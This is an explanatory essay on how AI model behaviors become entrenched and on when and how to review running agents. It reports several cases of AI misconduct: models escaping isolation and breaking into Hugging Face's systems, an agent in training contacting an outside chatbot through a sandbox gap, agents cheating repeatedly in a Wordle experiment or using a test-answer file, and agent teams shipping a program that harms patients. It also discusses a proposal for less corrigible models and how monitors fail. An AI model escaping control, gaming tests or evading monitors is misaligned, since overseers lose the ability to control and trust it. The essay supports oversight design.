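The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days. They also influenced later models, which matters more for Forethought's thesis. OpenAI said that user feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered friendlier styles and controls for warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that the newer models also had more safeguards to discourage the kind of relationships some users had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI kept only some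 of GPT-4o's manner, so users slowed the change but did not bind the company to the old behavior.

The number of people strongly attached to GPT-4o is hard to estimate. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the first protest and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of dependence at work in about 13%. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag. OpenAI reported that by January just 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that figure probably understates demand because only paying users could choose it.

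The episode also does not show that early experience mattered more. GPT-4o was the default for longer than any of its successors, and people may have become attached to it just by using it for so long. To test for an early effect, a researcher could compare people who started with GPT-4o to people who came to it from an older model, after both groups had used it for the same number of months.

Developers had an easier time because a company can keep an old model running for them while it changes the new one. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* similarly offers organizations older models for a limited period while they adapt their work. These arrangements reduce the pressure to make each new model behave like the last. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes GPT-4o users who tried to preserve the model themselves by using it to train their own copies, deliberately passing on its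 behavior through training data.

### When the public expects a behavior

The fourth channel depends on what people know about current models. Suppose everyone knows the major models are impartial about politicians and the companies that built them. If a government then demanded a model loyal to its leader, the public would recognize a break with the past and might protest, change providers or call for regulation. If people didn't expect impartiality, the same demand might attract little attention.

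Forethought gives no historical case of behavior rules passing from one model generation to the next, and considers the strength of the effect undetermined. The effect could grow if only a few companies trained leading models or if regulators settled on fixed standards. It could weaken if many companies offered models with different behavior. OpenAI has dedicated the Model Spec to the public domain, so other developers can copy its rules, which might spread OpenAI's choices across the industry.

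Forethought expects public norms to protect good behavior more than bad, so resistance to change is not always a problem. If a company made every behavior easy to change, the behaviors people are right to defend would also be easier to remove.

### Preparing a change before anyone needs it

One response would be to choose rules that are good in almost any future. Forethought suggests deep honesty and a lack of loyalty to small groups but finds few other candidates, so it makes two further proposals.

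The first is to prepare for important changes, which Forethought calls building transition infrastructure. A company would write an alternative set of rules and consult the people who would have to agree to it. It would then create the training data and tests, try the rules on a small internal model, and perhaps release that model to a limited group. If the company later decided to switch, it would already have done most of the slow work.

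OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, which allows a rough comparison. In August 2025, users had no warning and no close substitute, and OpenAI reversed its decision within days. In February 2026, they had two weeks' notice and newer models with adjustable warmth, and OpenAI did not reverse the decision. Preparation may have helped, but most users had also stopped using GPT-4o by then. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of rights, which suggests that how a company makes a change affects how users react.

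Forethought's main example is a more controversial proposal to prepare models that are less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept human correction and control, in case it later seems better for them to act on their own judgment of what is good. Anthropic's constitution already mentions this possibility. Forethought admits that the idea is disputed and may be wrong. The preparations would also make it easier to loosen human control during a crisis, when the people in charge would have little time to think and good reason to doubt their models. A company could reduce this danger by also preparing stricter rules and requiring more approval for a switch that would be hard to reverse.

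### Agents that deal with other people

User habits and software can only make a behavior hard to change once people are using it. Forethought concedes that the most important uses of AI may not have begun, in which case companies can still choose many of the rules that will matter most. Its second proposal is to look for "wet cement" moments, when a model gains a new ability and nobody has decided how it should behave.

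One such moment comes when agents deal with people who are not their users. If an owner asks her agent to sell a used car, the agent may have to decide whether to tell a buyer about a fault he hasn't asked about, whether to invent a rival offer if she tells it to, and whether to lower the price if the buyer threatens to leave bad reviews. Forethought notes that agents currently behave inconsistently with outsiders. When Claude ran a vending machine, it might give an overly generous deal to someone who asked nicely or drive an extremely hard bargain.

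Forethought suspects that these defaults could be even harder to change than rules about refusing requests, because they might become social norms. If people came to assume that every selling agent bluffs, buyers might not believe one that told the truth. But Forethought has no evidence yet that the first defaults would be the ones to last, and the decisive period could come later, as it did with typewriters.

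A company could test whether a default becomes harder to change with time. It would start every customer of a new selling agent on the same rules about bluffing, then switch one randomly chosen group to stricter rules after a month and another after a year. If many more people in the second group objected or turned the new rules off, the default would have become harder to change. As in the crossed test, each group would need controls. These would be customers who had used the agent for just as long but kept the original rules.

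Forethought's other main example is an agent that can see its user's home through a camera and could infer things about her health or finances that she never told it. If the agent notices a pill bottle on the table while helping her plan a trip, mentioning it may seem intrusive, but saying nothing could deprive her of a useful warning about her medication. A company can still choose either default without disrupting users' habits, because few people have used such an agent long enough to expect one or the other.

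## When people check a running agent, and when checking would do most good

A company can choose an agent's defaults before release. After that, the owner decides how closely to watch the agent, and experienced owners tend to watch differently from beginners.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off and let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

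Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, rather than giving up oversight. A beginner who approves every edit can refuse a bad one, so she seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and step in.

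That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of how careful users are. Only 32% of interruptions in a sample of 500,000 supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some came from users who already had all the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

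The most experienced group is unusual, too. The comparison covered only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If cautious users tend to stop using the tool early, the rate of automatic approval would rise with experience even if no user became less cautious.

On balance, the data suggest that oversight has changed in kind more than it has declined, but this oversight is of the work in progress. An owner can interrupt a bad edit without reading the lesson the agent later saves about it. Neither rate measures how often people read an agent's memory, which holds much of what will affect a long-running agent's later tasks.

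Anthropic also measured the user's experience, not the agent's age. An owner with 750 past sessions may well let a new agent run freely from the first day. If agents do have a sensitive period at launch, she would review few of her agent's actions during it. A beginner would review more but know less about what to look for.

People were also less involved in difficult work. In requests from outside developers' software, a person had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A model made these classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. Claude Code partly compensated by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that has stored a mistaken lesson may be too confident in it to ask.

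Anthropic advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. It later reported that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, and few people could read every command carefully for that long.

### Reviews before a model moves on

Developers do much of their checking at set points. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

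During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust the model's own behavior to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Staff use greatly increases the risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the period of staff use.

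The earlier stages have their own reviews because a model can do harm long before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do nothing to catch misbehavior during training or internal use. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during an internal security test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main one was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review just before release would never have examined it.

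Even a review at the right stage can miss faults that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Existing tests missed unwanted behaviors that OpenAI discovered only when a limited group of staff began using the model. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it restored limited access.

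OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI already knew about the faults in those situations, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards catch new ones.

OpenAI has since proposed checks during training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk.

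All of these reviews concern the model. A customer's agent that runs on the model starts collecting its own notes and habits afterward, and only the customer or the company hosting the agent can review those.

### Who is responsible for the whole

The timing of a check matters less if nobody is responsible for what it is meant to find. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

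No program could meet both the treatment goal and the cost goal. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that treated 27 of those 28 and discharged everyone else would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would balance the two goals.

Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that if a model's teams behave well on one task, they will behave well on another.

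Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organizing the teams:

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Another agent must approve each part | Unreliable, even when the reviewers looked for safety problems |
| All agents share a group chat | Some improvement with two models on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent |
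| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Large with several models, uneven with others |
| Safety specification and safety lead together | The most reliable |

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it after noticing. Controlling for these three behaviors reduced the average gap between teams and single agents from 24 points to 4. The safety lead seems to have worked largely by restoring these behaviors. The specification hardly changed them and may instead have made each programmer more cautious. On the news task, the three behaviors explained much less of the gap.

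The researchers put the lead and the specification in place at launch and didn't add either one halfway through a project. Their results therefore don't show that early assignment works better than late assignment, or that a lead would still be testing carefully in the third month. The researchers also used only Claude models. The results do suggest that an owner gains little by adding more checks of separate parts. Someone needs the job of testing the whole system and the authority to repair it, and the same probably applies to an agent whose memory, skills and project files affect one another.

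### Cheap to change, hard to judge

OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model only by letting people use it. David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but don't yet know what is wrong with it. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

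A single mistaken lesson in an agent's memory can show both sides. Suppose one other item depends on the lesson at first, and the number of dependents (notes, scripts and finished work) grows by 10% a day. After t days there are

1.1ᵗ

dependents, or 1.9 after a week and 17 after 30 days. Suppose also that on any given day there is a 5% chance that the lesson causes a failure somebody notices.

| Days since the mistake | Chance that somebody has noticed | Dependents if growth never slows | Dependents if growth levels off at 100 |
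|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 30% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 79% | 17 | 15 |
| 60 | 95% | 304 | 75 |
| 90 | 99% | 5,313 | 98 |

After a week there is still little to repair, but the owner probably doesn't know that anything needs repair. After two months she almost certainly knows, but by then she has dozens or hundreds of items to check.

The growth rate, the chance of noticing and the ceiling of 100 are all assumptions. Real growth levels off because the agent runs out of related tasks, its memory fills up, or newer records crowd out the old ones. Waiting from day 7 to day 30 makes the repair eight times as large, but waiting from day 90 to day 120 barely increases it. An owner who discovers a mistake after three months should still stop the harm it is doing, but she can take time to plan a thorough cleanup.

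As with the frozen test suite, the amount of repair work depends on how long ago the mistake happened, not on the agent's age. A review at launch can't catch a lesson that goes wrong on day 200. Extra checks in the first week are worthwhile only if agents make more mistakes then, or if early mistakes spread faster or take longer to correct.

The dilemma is also less strict for agents than for many technologies. Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to reverse. An owner can't know at launch which lesson her agent will get wrong, but she can make later corrections easier by saving a clean copy, turning on version history and having the harness record the source of each memory. Letting a few people use the agent first, as OpenAI did with its staff, reveals some faults before many people depend on it.

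### Four review policies

Consider an agent that runs for twelve weeks and has three faults. At launch, its owner gives it a payment card it doesn't need. On day 20, it writes a mistaken lesson. On day 45, it first opens a file of test answers, which it keeps using. The middle columns show when each policy would end each fault, assuming reviewers recognize every fault in the material they review.

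| Policy | Payment card | Mistaken lesson | Answer file | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy review at launch | Before launch | Never | Never | A later launch |
| Review every 14 days | Day 14 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Staff time, even when nothing is wrong |
| Review after certain events | When the agent first uses the card | After a visible failure, if there is one | Day 45, if a monitor covers the file | Constant monitoring and false alarms |
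| Reset to the launch copy every 28 days | Never, since each reset restores it | Day 28 | Day 56, though the agent may find the file again | Useful learning |

A launch review works best for faults in how people set up the agent, such as loose permissions, contradictory instructions or a missing backup, because reviewers can find these before the agent does anything. A review at launch can't cover lessons that the agent hasn't written yet.

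With reviews at fixed intervals, the owner has to decide how often to hold them. If mistakes arise at random times and spread by 10% a day, the average mistake will have become this many items by the next review, T days after the last one:

(1.1ᵀ − 1) / (T × ln 1.1)

If a mistake leaves 1.4 items to repair with weekly reviews and 5.8 with reviews every 30 days, and if a review takes an hour and each repair takes 15 minutes, weekly reviews save time overall once the agent makes more than about three such mistakes a month. This calculation leaves out the harm mistakes do before anyone finds them, which is a reason to review more often.

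Reviews triggered by events can be much faster. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the job for about another two and a half hours. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has since built a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. People still have to make that decision, so the faster system helps only if they know in advance who can use it and on what evidence.

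Checking quickly matters most for faults that repeat. In the Wordle experiment, agents that had cheated once nearly always cheated again, so stopping the first cheat could prevent many more. This policy's weakness is that someone has to choose which events trigger a check. A monitor for forbidden files and unexpected payments won't catch an agent that gradually becomes less thorough, or a saved program that omits a few contacts without reporting an error.

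Monitoring also requires extra computing, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts at 20% for OpenAI during development. False alarms take up people's attention. Suppose one session in 1,000 contains a fault, and a monitor flags 90% of faulty sessions and 1% of harmless ones. The owner would see about eleven false alarms for each real one, and might soon start dismissing alarms unread. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less.

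These policies work better together, since each misses faults that another would find. People can also schedule reviews around predictable events, such as a change of model, a new owner or a planned summary of the memory. A review just before the summary is especially useful, because the summary may erase links that a later repair would need.

A company with several hundred agents could replace the assumed numbers with measured ones. It would assign the policies at random and give each the same budget, counting staff time, computing and work lost to resets. It would then plant the same harmless faults in every group, some in the first week and some in the tenth, and record how long each fault lasted, how much work it affected and how well the agents did their ordinary tasks. It should also leave one group without reviews, since some faults disappear by themselves.

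### As often as the deepest changing layer

Tallam advises matching the pace of reviews to "the deepest active mutable layer," meaning the deepest of Tallam's five layers that is still changing. If an agent's self-description changes twice a year but its memory changes daily, reviews should keep up with the memory, even though the self-description is the easiest layer to read. Otherwise, the overseer may restore an old self-description after the agent's memory has already absorbed the newer one.

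The rule needs some adjustment, because the deepest layer isn't always the one that changes most often. If a company retrains its agent's model once a month, the weights are the deepest changing layer, and following the rule literally would mean monthly reviews. But the agent writes memories every day, and a month of unread mistakes could go into the next training run. The company should check the memories before each run, while they are still text that someone can delete, and test the new model afterward.

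When an agent's weights are fixed, its memory is the deepest layer that still changes, and it may change in every session. No owner will read it that often. A program could screen each new record as the agent writes it and send the doubtful ones to the owner, who would also read a random sample of the rest to see what the program misses.

Tallam's reason for the rule is that delay is itself a risk. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, delay mattered much less when the repair covered both a wrong fact and the conclusions drawn from it. So an owner who keeps good records of where each memory came from can wait longer between checks than one who doesn't.

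### What a reset removes, and what it preserves

One advantage of a scheduled reset over any review is that nobody has to find the fault. If an agent picked up a subtle bad habit in its third week, restoring a clean copy in its fourth would remove whatever part of the habit was in its stored state. This might work even for faults that no reviewer would have recognized.

A reset also erases everything else the agent has learned. Ding and colleagues describe persistence as useful because an agent can avoid repeating work, tailor itself to one person or codebase, and adapt without further training. Froger and colleagues' agents, for instance, had to inspect more of a project before editing it when each issue came in a fresh session. If an agent needs ten sessions to learn its way around a project, resetting it every 50 sessions makes it spend a fifth of its time relearning. The agent could also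 lose track of a refund it had promised a customer, unless its open commitments are stored where the reset doesn't erase them.

A reset does not always prevent the fault from returning. The same owner will give the restored agent the same kinds of tasks, and it may learn the same wrong lesson from them. A reset also does not undo invoices already sent or change the owner's habits.

Resets also make the launch conditions more important. If an agent is never reset, a poor example in its first instruction file may gradually lose influence as newer records accumulate. If the agent returns to its launch copy every month, the example regains its full influence each time. A mistake in the copy would persist for as long as the resets continued, even if the agent had no tendency to form imprints. An owner who relies on resets therefore needs the heavy launch review more than other owners do, and she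 should review the copy again whenever the work changes.

She can get some of the benefit without losing what the agent has learned. Once a month, she could start a clean copy, give it and the working agent the same twenty tasks in separate test folders, and compare the results. Where the working agent does better, it has learned something worth keeping. Where it skips a test or sends an email that the clean copy would have asked about, she can trace that behavior through its memory and files. The comparison would take forty test runs and the time to read them. It would not reveal the unneeded payment card, because both agents would have it.
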